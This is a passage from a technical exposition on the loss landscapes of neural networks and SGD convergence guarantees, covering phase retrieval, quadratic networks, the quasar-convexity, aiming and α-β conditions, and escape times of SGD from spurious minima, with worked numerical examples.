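The noise drops out because its mean is zero. Since σ is increasing, the first and last factors always have the same sign, so the product is never negative. Using the bounds on the slope, Ma shows that it is at least 2γ(L(w) − L(w*)). A small gradient step therefore always brings w closer to w*, and w* is the only local minimum.

This inequality also gives a step count for SGD that uses a new example at every step. Suppose that the algorithm pulls w back to length R whenever it gets longer. A batch gradient has length at most 2B here. Following the squared distance ‖w − w*‖² through T steps, as one does for convex losses, shows that for a suitable step size the average excess loss over the run is at most

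‖w₀ − w*‖·B/(γ√T).

For the logistic function with B = R = 1, γ is about 0.197. Starting from w = 0, SGD needs at most about 260,000 steps to reach an average excess of 0.01.

On a fixed training set of n examples in d dimensions, the noise no longer cancels exactly. Ma proves that every stationary point of length at most R still lies within a distance of order √(d log n/n) of w*. The bound also has a factor B/γ², which grows as the activation flattens. Within radius R, the noise can therefore shift the minimum slightly but can't create new ones far from w*. Halving the bound takes about four times as many examples.

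The proof fails for arbitrary labels because no w* then makes the gradient's noise term vanish. A spurious minimum can occur with just one parameter and two examples. Suppose a logistic neuron σ(wx) is trained on x = 10 with label 0 and x = 1 with label 0.9. The loss has its global minimum of 0.054 near w = −0.21, where the neuron fits neither label exactly. It also has a local minimum of 0.25 near w = 2.20, where the neuron fits the second example perfectly and its output on the first is so close to 1 that the sigmoid's slope there is practically zero. No increasing function of x fits these labels, and Ma notes that without assumptions on the data the problem is intractable in the worst case.

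### Phase retrieval

Phase retrieval is the corresponding problem with an activation that is not increasing. The task is to recover a vector θ* from the sizes |x·θ*| of its projections, without their signs. It arises in optics and crystallography, where detectors record the intensity of a wave but not its phase. Both θ* and −θ* are solutions, so the loss is not convex.

Suppose the inputs are Gaussian, with d coordinates. SGD with one new example per step can then use the update

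w ← w − (x·w − s|x·θ*|)x/‖x‖², where s is the sign of x·w.

The step moves w to the nearest point that agrees with the example. Once w is close to θ*, s is nearly always the right sign, and each example reduces the squared error by a fraction 1/d on average. For d = 1,000, reducing the error by a factor of 100 takes about 9,200 examples.

The start is harder because a random w is almost perpendicular to θ*, with an overlap of about 1/√d. In a rough calculation, the overlap grows by a constant factor every d steps, so it takes on the order of d log d examples to become sizeable. *Stable Recovery and Benign Overparameterized Landscapes for Phase Retrieval* (2026) cites an earlier paper, co-written by Vershynin, which shows that online SGD solves a non-smooth version of the problem from an arbitrary starting point.

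Full-batch methods depend more on where they start, because nothing pushes them off a saddle. *Convergence Analysis of Reshaped Wirtinger Flow with Random Initialization for Phase Retrieval* (2025) analyses one such gradient method for this problem from a random start. Its proof assumes fresh Gaussian measurements, as online SGD does.

Label noise keeps this update from converging to θ*. If each label has random error with standard deviation 0.1, the update still fits every example exactly, including the noise. The progress from each example balances the added noise when the distance to θ* is also about 0.1. Getting closer requires step sizes that shrink over time.

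### Quadratic networks and the width threshold

Phase retrieval with squared measurements amounts to fitting a quadratic network, whose activation squares its input, with one neuron. With m neurons, the output is Σ(wⱼ·x)² = xᵀZx, where Z = WWᵀ and the columns of W are the weight vectors. The output is linear in Z, so a squared loss is convex in Z. The only non-convexity comes from writing Z as WWᵀ. Weight decay adds a multiple of the trace of Z, which is also convex in Z.

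If the network has at least as many neurons as input coordinates (m ≥ d), every local minimum is global. At a stationary point, GW = 0, where G is the gradient of the loss with respect to Z.

1. If W has rank d, then G = 0. Since the loss is convex in Z, the point is a global minimum.
2. If W has a lower rank, some combination u of the neurons gives Wu = 0. Adding a small multiple of vuᵀ to W, for any vector v, changes Z by a small multiple of vvᵀ. At a local minimum this cannot lower the loss, so vᵀGv ≥ 0 for every v. Together with GW = 0 and convexity, this makes Z the best of all the matrices without negative eigenvalues, which include every matrix of the form WWᵀ.

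The argument does not rely on interpolation. With d = m = 100, the symmetric matrix Z has 5,050 free entries, and the conclusion holds for both 2,000 and 20,000 noisy examples. Erba, Troiani and colleagues (2025) use this equivalence in *The Nuclear Route* to compute the training and test error of the global minimum for large d. They find that these errors do not depend on the width once m ≥ d, if the weight decay is adjusted to match.

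The second step also applies when m is smaller than d, so only local minima that use all m neurons can be spurious. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks* (Martin, Biroli and Bach, 2026) studies this narrower case. The teacher network has κ*d neurons, the student has κd, and the number of Gaussian examples is a fixed multiple of d², as d goes to infinity. Training follows gradient flow with weight decay.

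They find a threshold κ_min below 1. When κ is above it, gradient flow reaches the best matrix Z of any rank, just as a network with m ≥ d would. Below the threshold, gradient flow ends at a higher loss that depends on the width. Their analysis of training with added noise, in the limit where the noise vanishes, suggests that this loss is still the global minimum for that width. The threshold is the rank of the best matrix divided by d. Stronger weight decay lowers it, while label noise tends to raise it because the network uses extra neurons to fit that noise.

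The mechanism is the same as in the two-parameter example. According to Martin and colleagues, gradient flow at late times behaves as though it were minimising ‖WWᵀ − M‖² plus weight decay, where M is the teacher's matrix plus random noise. More data and cleaner labels reduce this noise. Gradient flow ends up keeping the m largest eigenvalues of M, reduced by a fixed amount, and dropping any that are negative. All local minima of this simplified loss are global.

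The width also affects the speed of convergence. The squared distance to the final matrix falls as t⁻³ above the threshold and as t⁻¹ below it, so training ten times as long reduces it by a factor of 1,000 in the first case and only 10 in the second. In a narrow network, SGD has to separate the eigenvalues just above the cutoff from those just below, and these get closer together as d grows. As in the rank-one problem, small gaps make the separation slow.

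These results are not a complete proof, because Martin and colleagues replace the inputs' products by Gaussian matrices and assume that the distant past stops affecting the training dynamics. They support both steps with simulations, mostly at d = 100, that agree closely with the predictions. In one set of simulations, the teacher has 0.3d neurons and the student 0.35d, which puts the student below the threshold for most dataset sizes. The results cover gradient flow and gradient descent, but not SGD.

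### How more data can remove spurious minima

Adding data can simplify the loss surface of a small model, because the training loss on n examples approaches the population loss as n grows. At a fixed parameter setting, the gradients of the two losses differ by roughly √(d/n). The training loss can have a stationary point far from the population minimum only where this difference cancels the population gradient, which becomes harder as n/d grows.

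For this to hold at every parameter setting at once, general results used to require n to be at least a constant times d log d. Montanari and Saeed (2026), in *Topological trivialization in non-convex empirical risk minimization*, show that a constant number of examples per parameter is typically enough if the population loss has a single minimum. They study models with Gaussian inputs whose loss depends on the parameters only through θ·x. They use the Kac-Rice formula, which computes the expected number of local minima by integrating over all parameter settings. Above a threshold for n/d, this number no longer grows exponentially with n, and all the local minima in the region they study have nearly the same loss and the same distance from the true parameters. They expect that there is only one local minimum but do not prove it.

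Their explicit condition for linear regression with a non-convex loss requires the loss function's second derivative, averaged over the data, to stay bounded away from zero at every distance up to a chosen radius from the true parameters. For example, suppose this average is at least K/2, where K is the largest absolute value of the second derivative. With K = 1, a radius of 1 and a lower cutoff of 0.1 on the typical size of the loss function's slope, the condition holds for n/d above about 730.

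The actual threshold can be far lower. Montanari and Saeed test the Tukey loss, which is close to a parabola for small errors and constant for large ones, so outliers cannot dominate the fit. In their example, 98% of the labels have an error of about ±0.35 and 2% have an error of about ±3.5, while the loss is flat for errors beyond ±1. From numerical solutions of their equations, they conjecture a threshold of about 5 examples per parameter. In simulations consistent with this, gradient descent from different random starts on the same data gave clearly different answers at low ratios of examples to parameters and the same answer above the threshold.

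Other minima may remain far from the true parameters, because the Tukey loss is flat there. If every example's error is larger than 1, the gradient is zero. The experiments avoided this region by starting from parameter vectors of length 1.

For phase retrieval, Maillard, Bonnaire and Biroli (2026), in *Topological Exploration of High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Landscapes*, also find a finite ratio n/d above which the spurious minima disappear. They use Gaussian inputs, a loss that measures relative error, and calculations at the level of rigour usual in theoretical physics. Saddles with only a few downward directions remain at every finite ratio.

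The absence of spurious minima is sufficient for gradient descent to succeed here, but not necessary. As n/d grows, a typical spurious minimum acquires a downward direction towards θ* and becomes a saddle, at ratios where the count still predicts exponentially many minima. In simulations with 512 parameters, full-batch gradient descent from starting points unrelated to θ* began to succeed close to the ratio at which this happens. At lower ratios it got stuck in minima whose loss and curvature matched the predictions.

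More data removes only the minima that a finite sample creates. The spurious minima of ReLU student networks as wide as their teacher networks are minima of the population loss, so they remain however many examples there are.

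## Guarantees from assumptions about the loss surface

The proofs for small models rely on calculating the shape of the loss surface. Nobody can do this for most realistic networks, so another group of theorems assumes the surface has some property and derives what SGD would do on it. One such assumption, the PL inequality, concerns the length of the gradient, while most of the conditions below concern its direction.

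They share one calculation. Let η be the step size, because α has another meaning in the last of these conditions. An SGD step with batch gradient g changes the squared distance to a point W* by

‖W′ − W*‖² − ‖W − W*‖² = −2η g·(W − W*) + η²‖g‖².

If g·(W − W*) is positive on average, a small enough step brings SGD closer to W*.

### Quasar-convexity

A loss is quasar-convex with respect to a global minimum W* if some θ > 0 satisfies

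∇L(W)·(W − W*) ≥ θ(L(W) − L*)

at every W. Ma's inequality for one neuron with noisy labels is an example, with θ = 2γ. At a stationary point the left side is zero, so the loss there must equal L*. This excludes saddles and spurious minima. As for that neuron, if the batch gradients have bounded length, the average excess loss over T steps shrinks as 1/√T for a suitable step size, and interpolation is not needed.

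Symmetry is the main obstacle in networks. Swapping two hidden neurons along with their weights gives new parameters that compute the same function, so global minima come in copies. Near an isolated copy, descent leads to that copy instead of W*. The two-parameter matrix model has global minima at (√2, 0) and (−√2, 0). At (−1.3, 0) its gradient is (0.40, 0), so descent moves left, away from (√2, 0), and the inequality fails for W* = (√2, 0).

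### The aiming condition

Liu, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues (2023), in *Aiming towards the minimizers*, replace the fixed W* with whichever global minimum is nearest. Writing W̄ for that point, their aiming condition is

∇L(W)·(W − W̄) ≥ θL(W).

The difference matters when the minima form a curved valley. For the loss ½(v − u²)², every point on the parabola v = u² is a global minimum. At (0.1, 0.015), just above the parabola, the descent direction points towards the parabola but slightly away from the origin. The loss is therefore not quasar-convex with respect to the origin or, for similar reasons, any other fixed point on the parabola. It does satisfy the aiming condition near the origin.

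The theorem also needs every example's loss to be non-negative and smooth with constant C, and the training loss to grow at least as fast as (μ/2) times the squared distance to the nearest minimum. Because a smooth non-negative loss ℓ satisfies ‖∇ℓ‖² ≤ 2Cℓ, the calculation above gives

E[dist(W′)²] ≤ (1 − μη(θ − Cη)) dist(W)².

With η = θ/(2C), every step reduces the expected squared distance by a fraction μθ²/(4C). The number of steps grows in proportion to C/μ, as it does for full gradient descent. Earlier results for SGD under the PL inequality and interpolation needed a number of steps proportional to roughly (C/μ)². If C/μ is 1,000 and θ is 1, the number of steps needed falls from millions to thousands.

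SGD must also stay where the condition holds. Liu and colleagues show that if the condition holds within 2r of the minima, a run that starts within √δ·r of them stays within 2r with probability at least 1 − δ. For a 99% guarantee, the run must start within r/10 of the minima.

Close to the minima, any sufficiently smooth loss with the growth property satisfies the aiming condition with θ close to 2, because a parabola satisfies it with θ exactly 2. The hard part is showing that the condition holds as far out as the starting point. For fully connected networks with l hidden layers, Liu and colleagues prove this on a ball of radius r when the width is of order nr^(6l+2)/λ², up to logarithms, where n is the number of examples and λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the tangent kernel at the start. The guarantee for SGD requires r to be of order 1/(δ√λ), where δ is the failure probability. With one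 hidden layer, 1,000 examples, λ = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, that width is about 10¹⁷ neurons.

Small networks cannot satisfy the condition in this form, for two reasons. First, if L* is above zero, the inequality fails at the global minimum, where the left side is zero and the right side is θL*. Replacing L(W) with L(W) − L* fixes only the first problem. Second, if two copies of the global minimum are isolated points, the loss must rise along every path between them, and under mild conditions the lowest pass between them is a stationary point above L*. Like quasar-convexity, aiming rules out such points, so it can hold only in separate regions around each copy. In a wide network, the minima can instead form a connected surface.

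### One-point convexity after smoothing

A third condition allows some spurious minima if gradient noise can smooth them away. In *An Alternative View*, Kleinberg, Li and Yuan (2018) track the point y = W − η∇L(W), where a full gradient step from W would land. The batch gradient differs from the full one by noise ω, so SGD lands at y − ηω and computes its next gradient there. On average, y therefore takes a gradient descent step on the smoothed loss L̃(y) = E[L(y − ηω)], which averages L over the points where SGD could land.

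Their assumption is that, for some target W* and some c > 0,

∇L̃(y)·(y − W*) ≥ c‖y − W*‖².

Suppose also that the norm of ω never exceeds r, and that η is less than each of 1/(2C), c/C² and 1/(2c). Let λ = 2ηc − η²C² and b = η²r²(1 + ηC)². Then, with probability at least 1/2, y comes within a distance √(20b/λ) of W*. It also stays in a ball around W* whose squared radius grows logarithmically with the number of further steps.

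A rippled parabola shows both the idea and its limits. Let

L(w) = w²/2 + 0.05(1 − cos 20w).

The global minimum is at 0, with spurious minima on both sides, the nearest at about ±0.30. If the noise moves w by ±π/40 (about ±0.079) with equal probability, the ripples cancel exactly. The smoothed loss is then w²/2 plus a constant, so the assumption holds with c = 1. But C = 21, and the theorem's restriction on the step size makes the radius √(20b/λ) larger than 7. All the spurious minima are within 1 of 0, so the theorem does not show that SGD escapes them.

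The bound is probably loose. Kleinberg and colleagues ran SGD 100 times on a spiky function with its minimum at 0. With little noise, some runs got stuck, and with a lot of noise, SGD behaved like a random walk. With moderate noise, most runs ended between −1.5 and 1.5, and restarting from there with less noise brought them closer to 0.

The target may not be a global minimum. Smoothing can remove a deep but narrow minimum, and SGD then settles in a broader valley with a higher loss.

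Kleinberg and colleagues tested the condition on real networks by training a ResNet with about 1.2 million parameters and a DenseNet with about 0.8 million on the image datasets CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They took the parameters after the last of 300 epochs as W*. At the start of nearly every epoch, the negative gradient had a positive inner product with the direction to W*, and so did the negative gradients at 100 random points around the path. The exceptions were the first few epochs of the DenseNet on CIFAR-10. A VGG network with about a million parameters did not show the pattern.

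Using the last iterate as the target makes a positive result partly automatic. Adding up the squared-distance calculation over a run of K steps, with W_K as the target, gives

2η Σ g_k·(W_k − W_K) = ‖W₀ − W_K‖² + η² Σ‖g_k‖².

The right side is positive on any loss surface, so the steps of an SGD run point, on average, towards where the run ends, even if that is a poor local minimum. Only the signs at individual steps are informative. Kleinberg and colleagues measured the full gradient once per epoch, so the identity doesn't apply exactly to their test, but it suggests how much the test can show.

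They recognised that using the run's own endpoint was a problem, so they did a better experiment with networks of about 10,000 parameters on CIFAR-10. These networks are underparameterised by parameter count, since CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. For each architecture, 50 runs shared their first 10 epochs, then continued with different random batches and ended at least 40 apart. In every run, the negative gradients almost always pointed towards the endpoints of all the runs. The exceptions were 2 of 343,000 inner products for the ResNet and 0.1% for the DenseNet.

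This is evidence that the surface slopes in a consistent direction over a wide area, but not that runs converge to a global minimum. When the researchers lowered the step size at different times, runs ended in minima with different losses, although each run satisfied the condition with respect to the minimum it reached.

### A ball around the starting point

Chatterjee (2022), in *Convergence of gradient descent for deep neural networks*, gives a condition that one can in principle check before training. Take a ball of radius r around the starting point W₀, and let a be the smallest value of ‖∇L‖²/L in it, leaving out points where L is zero. The condition is

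4L(W₀) < r²a.

It implies that a point of zero loss exists, and that gradient descent with small enough steps stays in the ball and converges geometrically to such a point.

The argument is short in continuous time. The parameters move at speed ‖∇L‖ and √L falls at a rate of ‖∇L‖²/(2√L), so √L falls by ‖∇L‖/(2√L) per unit of distance travelled. Inside the ball ‖∇L‖ is at least √(aL), which makes this at least √a/2. Because √L cannot fall below zero, the path is at most 2√(L(W₀)/a) long. The condition makes this less than r, so the path stays inside the ball.

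The ball cannot contain a saddle or a spurious minimum with positive loss, because a would then be zero. The surface can have any shape outside the ball.

A model whose lowest loss L* is above zero can never satisfy the condition as stated, but one can apply it to L − L* instead. For the one-parameter model f(x) = wx on two points, L − L* is 1.25(w − 0.6)² and a = 5, so the condition holds exactly when r is greater than the distance from the starting value of w to 0.6. For a network, one would have to know L* and bound the gradient from below. The tangent kernel is the usual tool for that bound, but it is singular when there are fewer parameters than outputs.

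Chatterjee's network example has fixed width and depth, but it requires the n input vectors to be linearly independent, so each must have at least n coordinates. The first layer alone then has at least n weights, and even a single hidden neuron can fit every label. Chatterjee makes no claim for datasets with many more examples than coordinates.

The starting point is also special, with zero weights in the first layer, positive weights in the other hidden layers and large positive output weights. For a standard random start, the theorem guarantees only a positive probability of success, which can be tiny. The guarantee requires every weight after the first layer to fall between 2M and 3M for some M ≥ 1. In a network with two hidden layers of 5 neurons, this has probability at most about 10⁻¹⁶² under the usual Gaussian initialisation.

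An and Lu extend the result to SGD. They also assume that the gradient noise shrinks in proportion to the loss and that the loss is bounded away from zero near the edge of the ball. The probability that SGD ever leaves the ball is then at most a constant times the starting loss. If the starting loss is small enough, SGD converges to zero loss with probability as close to 1 as desired.

Such noise fades only if the model can interpolate. If the noise is only bounded, the loss falls too slowly with shrinking steps for An and Lu's argument to show that SGD stays in the ball. They also construct a case in which the parameters are certain to leave the ball. The construction rotates the noise at every step to point in the direction of the first step's noise, so the noise always pushes the parameters the same way. Batch noise averages to zero at every step, regardless of earlier steps, so this doesn't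 show that ordinary SGD would leave.

### The α-β-condition

All these conditions either exclude non-optimal stationary points where they hold or, in the smoothing case, require noise to remove them. Islamov and colleagues designed a weaker condition that allows them. It concerns each example separately. For constants α > β > 0, every W in some region must have a nearest global minimum W̄ such that, for every example i,

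∇ℓᵢ(W)·(W − W̄) ≥ α(ℓᵢ(W) − ℓᵢ(W̄)) − β(ℓᵢ(W) − ℓᵢ*).

Here ℓᵢ* is the lowest loss reachable on example i alone. Setting β = 0 recovers quasar-convexity when there is only one global minimum. Because the β term is subtracted, a larger β makes the condition easier to satisfy.

The resulting theorem for SGD assumes that every ℓᵢ is smooth with constant C and that η is at most (α − β)/(2C). After K steps, the lowest expected excess loss along the run satisfies

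min E[L(W_k) − L*] ≤ dist(W₀)²/(Kη(α − β)) + 2Cησ²_int/(α − β) + 2βσ²_int/(α − β).

The interpolation gap σ²_int is the average over examples of L* − ℓᵢ*. It measures how much higher the minimum average loss is when all examples are fitted together than when each is fitted separately. The first term of the bound vanishes as training goes on, and the second vanishes as the step size shrinks. The third is an error floor that depends on neither the number of steps nor the step size. The bound applies to the best point of the run, which isn't necessarily the last one.

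### What the condition says about the surface

Averaging the inequality over all the examples shows what it means for the full loss. The average of ℓᵢ(W̄) is L*, and the average of ℓᵢ* is L* − σ²_int, so

∇L(W)·(W − W̄) ≥ (α − β)(L(W) − L*) − βσ²_int.

At a stationary point the left side is zero, so the excess loss of every saddle and local minimum in the region is at most βσ²_int/(α − β). Above that level, the negative gradient must have a positive component towards a minimum. Below it, the condition does not guarantee this.

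The theorem's floor is twice this figure. The factor of two comes from a simplification in the proof. Keeping the exact terms gives a floor of (β + Cη)σ²_int/(α − β − Cη), which tends to βσ²_int/(α − β) as the step size shrinks. Even this sharper floor is never below the excess loss of the worst stationary point in the region. The theorem adds a convergence rate and also covers places, such as flat plains, where the gradient is small but not zero.

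A known bad stationary point therefore gives a lower bound on the floor. The two-parameter matrix model has a local maximum at the origin, where the loss is 1.00 above the minimum. If the condition holds in a region that includes the origin, the theorem's floor is at least 2.00. A run that never left the origin would satisfy that guarantee, although SGD provably solves this model.

If a model can interpolate, σ²_int is zero and the condition allows no bad stationary points. Student networks as wide as their teachers can reach zero loss but have spurious local minima, so the condition fails in any region that contains one of these minima, whatever α and β are. It therefore helps with bad minima only in models that cannot fit their data, which is the underparameterised case. Its usefulness there depends on the size of the floor.

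The floor is much larger when the loss surface has flat regions. Islamov and colleagues illustrate the condition with surfaces whose losses level off at 1 far from the minima, where the left side of the inequality tends to zero. If example i has loss c at W̄, and its loss could reach zero when fitted alone, the inequality becomes 0 ≥ α(1 − c) − β. This forces β/(α − β) to be at least (1 − c)/c for any choice of α and β. The table compares the resulting floor with the largest excess loss possible anywhere on the surface.

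| Surface | Interpolation gap | Smallest possible floor on the whole plane | Largest possible excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A straight valley, each example's loss s²/(1 + s²) for a shifted sum s of the parameters | 0.20 | 1.6 | 0.80 |
| Two pits, each example's loss d²/(1 + d²) at distance d from its centre | 0.32 | about 12.5 | 0.68 |
| Two pits, each example's loss 1 − exp(−d²) | 0.50 | about 1.1 million | 0.50 |
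| The three-example picture, a lopsided version of the previous row | 0.33 | about 3 million | 0.67 |

In every row, the guaranteed bound on the error is larger than the largest error anywhere on the surface. The examples still serve their purpose, which was to show that the condition can hold despite saddles and local minima.

### Why a large enough β works on a bounded set

For more realistic models, Islamov and colleagues prove that the condition holds on any bounded set that contains the global minima. Their examples are matrix factorisation with noise and a two-layer ReLU network with logistic loss and weight decay. Neither needs extra parameters. Rearranging the inequality shows why such a result is possible. It is equivalent to

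∇ℓᵢ(W)·(W − W̄) ≥ (α − β)(ℓᵢ(W) − ℓᵢ(W̄)) − β(ℓᵢ(W̄) − ℓᵢ*).

The last bracket measures how far the global minimum is from fitting example i. It depends on W only through the choice of W̄. Suppose it is at least c > 0 for every example, so that no example is fitted perfectly.

1. Fix the difference α − β, for example at 1.
2. On a bounded set, the losses and the gradients of such models are bounded. The left side and the first term on the right can then differ by at most some number B.
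3. Choose β = B/c. The last term is now at least as large as B, and the inequality holds everywhere in the set.

This uses almost nothing about the model. Any loss with bounded gradients would pass, however many bad minima it had.

The drawback is the size of the floor. Since σ²_int is the average misfit, it is at least c, so the floor 2βσ²_int is at least 2B. If B comes from bounding the two sides separately, it is also at least as large as the largest excess loss in the set, so the floor is at least twice any error SGD could make there.

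Suppose the ReLU network's hidden weight matrix and output weights each have norm at most 10, the inputs have length 1, and the smallest misfit is 0.1. The formula then gives α = 2,000, β = 1,999 and a floor of at least 400, whereas a network that outputs zero on every input has a logistic loss of 0.69.

The argument fails for a perfectly fitted example because its last bracket is zero, so the inequality must hold without the β term.

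The theorem also requires SGD to stay in the bounded set where the condition holds. Islamov and colleagues argue that regularisation amounts to a constraint on the parameters, but the proof for plain SGD includes no such constraint.

### Experiments

Since the proofs give such large constants, the case for the condition depends on experiments. Islamov and colleagues trained each network twice with the same random seed. They used the last iterate of the first run as a stand-in for the nearest global minimum. The second run followed the same path, and at each step they recorded the current batch's loss and gradient. They then looked for pairs (α, β), with α at least 0.1 above β, that satisfied the inequality at every step and for every seed. They mostly assumed that the lowest loss on each batch was zero.

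| Task | Networks | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST images | fully connected, 3 layers, varying width | SGD, 4 seeds |
| CIFAR-10 images | 2 convolutional layers, varying width | 4 seeds |
| CIFAR-100 images | ResNets with 9, 18 and 34 layers | SGD; also momentum and Adam for the smallest; 4 seeds |
| Four AlgoPerf benchmark workloads | recommendation model, U-Net, graph network, translation transformer | NAdamW, 3 seeds |
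| SlimPajama text | Pythia language models, 70M and 160M parameters | AdamW, 3 seeds |

Every case tested had pairs of α and β that worked. In the image experiments, the smallest workable values rose with width and then fell, peaking at 512 neurons for the fully connected network. These values also fell with depth and batch size, and for the 9-layer ResNet they were smaller under Adam than under SGD. The AlgoPerf workloads needed larger values than the small networks.

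Islamov and colleagues plot the workable pairs of α and β but do not tabulate β or the floor. They describe the product βσ²_int as stable across their experiments. That does not show whether the guarantee is informative, because the floor also depends on α − β, and many pairs satisfy the inequality. Adding the same positive number to α and β preserves the inequality but raises the floor.

The 70M language model trained on 1.25 billion tokens and the 160M model on 2.5 billion, or about 18 and 16 tokens per parameter, so both are underparameterised by that count. Each batch held about 524,000 tokens, fewer than one per 100 parameters, so either model could probably fit any single batch almost exactly. The interpolation gap is then nearly all of L*, and the floor is about 2β/(α − β) times L*. To guarantee a loss within 10% of the lowest possible, α would have to be at least 21 times β.

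Using the last iterate limits what the experiments can show. If a run ends in a spurious minimum, the test measures whether the gradients pointed towards that minimum. For plain SGD, the identity above already makes the inner products positive on average. Passing the test would then support a guarantee relative to the loss at the end of the run, but would not show whether that loss is near L*. The experiments also checked each point on the path only with the batch drawn there, while the definition covers every example at every point of a region. Islamov and colleagues acknowledge that they could check the condition only along the paths of particular optimizers.

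Their comparison with the older conditions is weakened by the same substitution but is still informative. They trained three-layer LSTMs, an older type of language model, with 35 and 45 million parameters. Early in training, the gradient pointed away from the direction that aiming requires. The PL inequality held along the path only with μ between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷. At μ = 10⁻⁷ and a step size of 1, the theory guarantees that the excess loss falls by a factor of e only after about 10 million steps.

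These models were far from interpolation, with a final loss of about 3.5. If L* is 3.5 and the lowest loss on each batch is zero, the floor is 7β/(α − β) above L*. Uniform guessing on Penn Treebank, with its usual vocabulary of 10,000 words, gives a loss of 9.2, so the floor is below the loss from guessing only if α is more than 2.2 times β.

Islamov and colleagues give several reasons to expect a floor that does not vanish. One sound reason is that SGD with small steps can get trapped near a bad local minimum. Another is that language models train to losses well above zero, but this is weaker evidence because the floor concerns the excess loss over L*, and L* is itself above zero in an underparameterised model.

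Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, also assume that the late phase of training is near a global minimum when they model transformers. They train models of 93 and 170 million parameters on at least 50 tokens per parameter, but do not test the assumption. They also find that larger batches lead to deeper basins and smaller batches to wider ones. If the batch size affects how deep a basin the run reaches, the last iterate cannot be a reliable substitute for the global minimum.

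## How long gradient noise takes to find a global minimum

The conditions in the previous section restrict the shape of the loss surface. Another kind of guarantee relies on noise and holds for models of any size. If every SGD step adds some randomness in every direction, an unlikely series of steps can carry a run out of any spurious minimum. A run that never ends will therefore eventually reach a global minimum, but the time this takes grows exponentially with the height of the barriers it must cross.

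### The escape time

One step of SGD is W ← W − η∇L(W) + ηξ, where ξ is the noise from using a batch. We assume that ξ is Gaussian with variance σ² in every direction, and count 1/η steps as one unit of time. The noise then adds a random displacement of variance ησ² in every direction per unit of time, so SGD behaves like a diffusion, which is gradient descent in continuous time plus random motion.

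To climb along a path at velocity v, SGD needs noise equal to v + ∇L at every step, enough to cancel the descent and supply the motion. The Gaussian probability of this value is proportional to exp(−‖v + ∇L‖²/(2σ²)). Multiplying over all the steps gives a probability of about exp(−S/η) for the whole path, with

S = (1/(2σ²)) ∫ ‖v + ∇L‖² dt.

Since ‖v + ∇L‖² = ‖v − ∇L‖² + 4v·∇L, and the integral of v·∇L is the total rise in loss, S is at least 2Δ/σ² for a climb of Δ. The cheapest path has v = ∇L, so it retraces gradient descent in reverse. The average number of steps before SGD escapes is roughly the inverse of this probability:

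exp(2Δ/(ησ²)).

With a barrier of Δ = 0.1, σ² = 1 and a step size of 0.02, the estimate is e¹⁰, or about 22,000 steps. Halving the step size to 0.01 raises it to e²⁰, or about 5 × 10⁸ steps. Doubling the batch size has the same effect because it halves σ².

The formula implies that a run of T steps is typically long enough to cross barriers up to about (ησ²/2) ln T. This limit is 6.9ησ² for a million steps and 10.4ησ² for a billion, so training a thousand times longer raises it by only half.

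### A theorem for general losses

The diffusion describes SGD well over finite times but not necessarily in the long run, as *Stochastic gradient descent with noise of machine learning type. Part II* (2021) warns, and escapes take exponentially long. Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Convergence Time of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-Convex Landscapes*, therefore analyse the discrete steps directly. They use large deviations theory, which estimates the probabilities of rare events. Their assumptions are that

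- the loss is twice continuously differentiable and smooth, and both the loss and the length of its gradient grow without limit far from the origin;
- the stationary points form a finite number of connected pieces;
- the noise has mean zero, some variance in every direction at every W, tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, and a size that grows at most in proportion to ‖W‖;
- the noise is strong enough for SGD to get from any piece to any other.

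Weight decay provides the growth of the loss if the rest of the loss has bounded slope. The number of parameters does not appear.

The difficulty of moving from one piece to another is the smallest S of any path from the first to the second that avoids the global minimum on the way. If the noise is not Gaussian, the integrand in S changes to match the noise distribution. With Gaussian noise, moving uphill to a neighbouring stationary point has difficulty 2/σ² times the rise in loss, and moving downhill has difficulty zero.

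The time to reach a global minimum depends on more than the direct route. Suppose the surface has these features from left to right, and σ² = 1.

| Feature | Loss |
|---|---|
| global minimum | 0 |
| left pass | 0.5 |
| valley where the run starts | 0.3 |
| right pass | 0.4 |
| side valley | 0.2 |

The climb from the start has weight 0.4 to the left pass and 0.2 to the right pass, and the climb out of the side valley has weight 0.4. Azizian and colleagues find the smallest total weight of a set of moves that connects every stationary point to the global minimum, here 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. They then subtract the smallest total weight of a set with one move fewer that leaves the start cut off from the global minimum, here 0.2. This gives an energy E = 0.6, which is twice the height of the climb from the side valley to the left pass.

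With η = 0.02, the average time is therefore about e³⁰, or 10¹³, steps. The direct climb from the start would take only about 5 × 10⁸ steps, but the run usually falls into the side valley first. Each return from there takes about 5 × 10⁸ steps, and SGD makes about 22,000 returns before it goes left instead of right.

Raising the right pass to 0.6 leaves E unchanged, for a different reason. Only about one run in 22,000 now enters the side valley before finishing, but a run that does stays there for about 2 × 10¹⁷ steps. A typical run finishes in about 5 × 10⁸ steps, while the average is still 10¹³ steps. The theorem is about the average, so it can greatly overstate the time most runs need.

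In general, let τ be the number of steps until SGD first comes within a distance δ of a global minimum. For every ε > 0, if η and δ are small enough,

exp((E − ε)/η) ≤ average of τ ≤ exp((E + ε)/η).

The lower bound also requires the global minimum to be hard enough for SGD to leave. With one spurious valley and σ² = 1, the stated condition implies that the loss rises by at least 288 around the global minimum. A constant this large is probably an artefact of the proof.

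The margin ε hides every factor that does not depend on the step size, and these factors can be very large in high dimensions. In the Eyring–Kramers formula, the standard escape formula for uniform noise, the wait is longer when the pass is narrow compared with the valley. If a model has 170 parameters and the loss curves four times as strongly at the pass as at the minimum in every direction across the path, the wait is about 2¹⁶⁹, or 10⁵¹, times longer than if the curvatures were equal. For a margin of ε = 0.02 to cover this factor, η would have to be below about 0.0002. The theorem does not specify how small η must be for a given loss.

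Azizian and colleagues tested the exponent on a two-parameter function with three valleys, with 500 runs at each step size. The logarithm of the time grew in proportion to 1/η, and a line with the predicted slope fitted the data almost as well as the best-fit line (R² of 0.97 against 0.99). The times formed two clusters, roughly one for runs that went straight to the global minimum and one for runs that first got trapped in the far valley. In a talk about this work, *How long until SGD finds the global minimum of a non-convex function?*, Malick (2026) shows a similar test with 12 step sizes and 10,000 runs at each. He lists momentum and Adam as open extensions.

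### Shallow spurious minima

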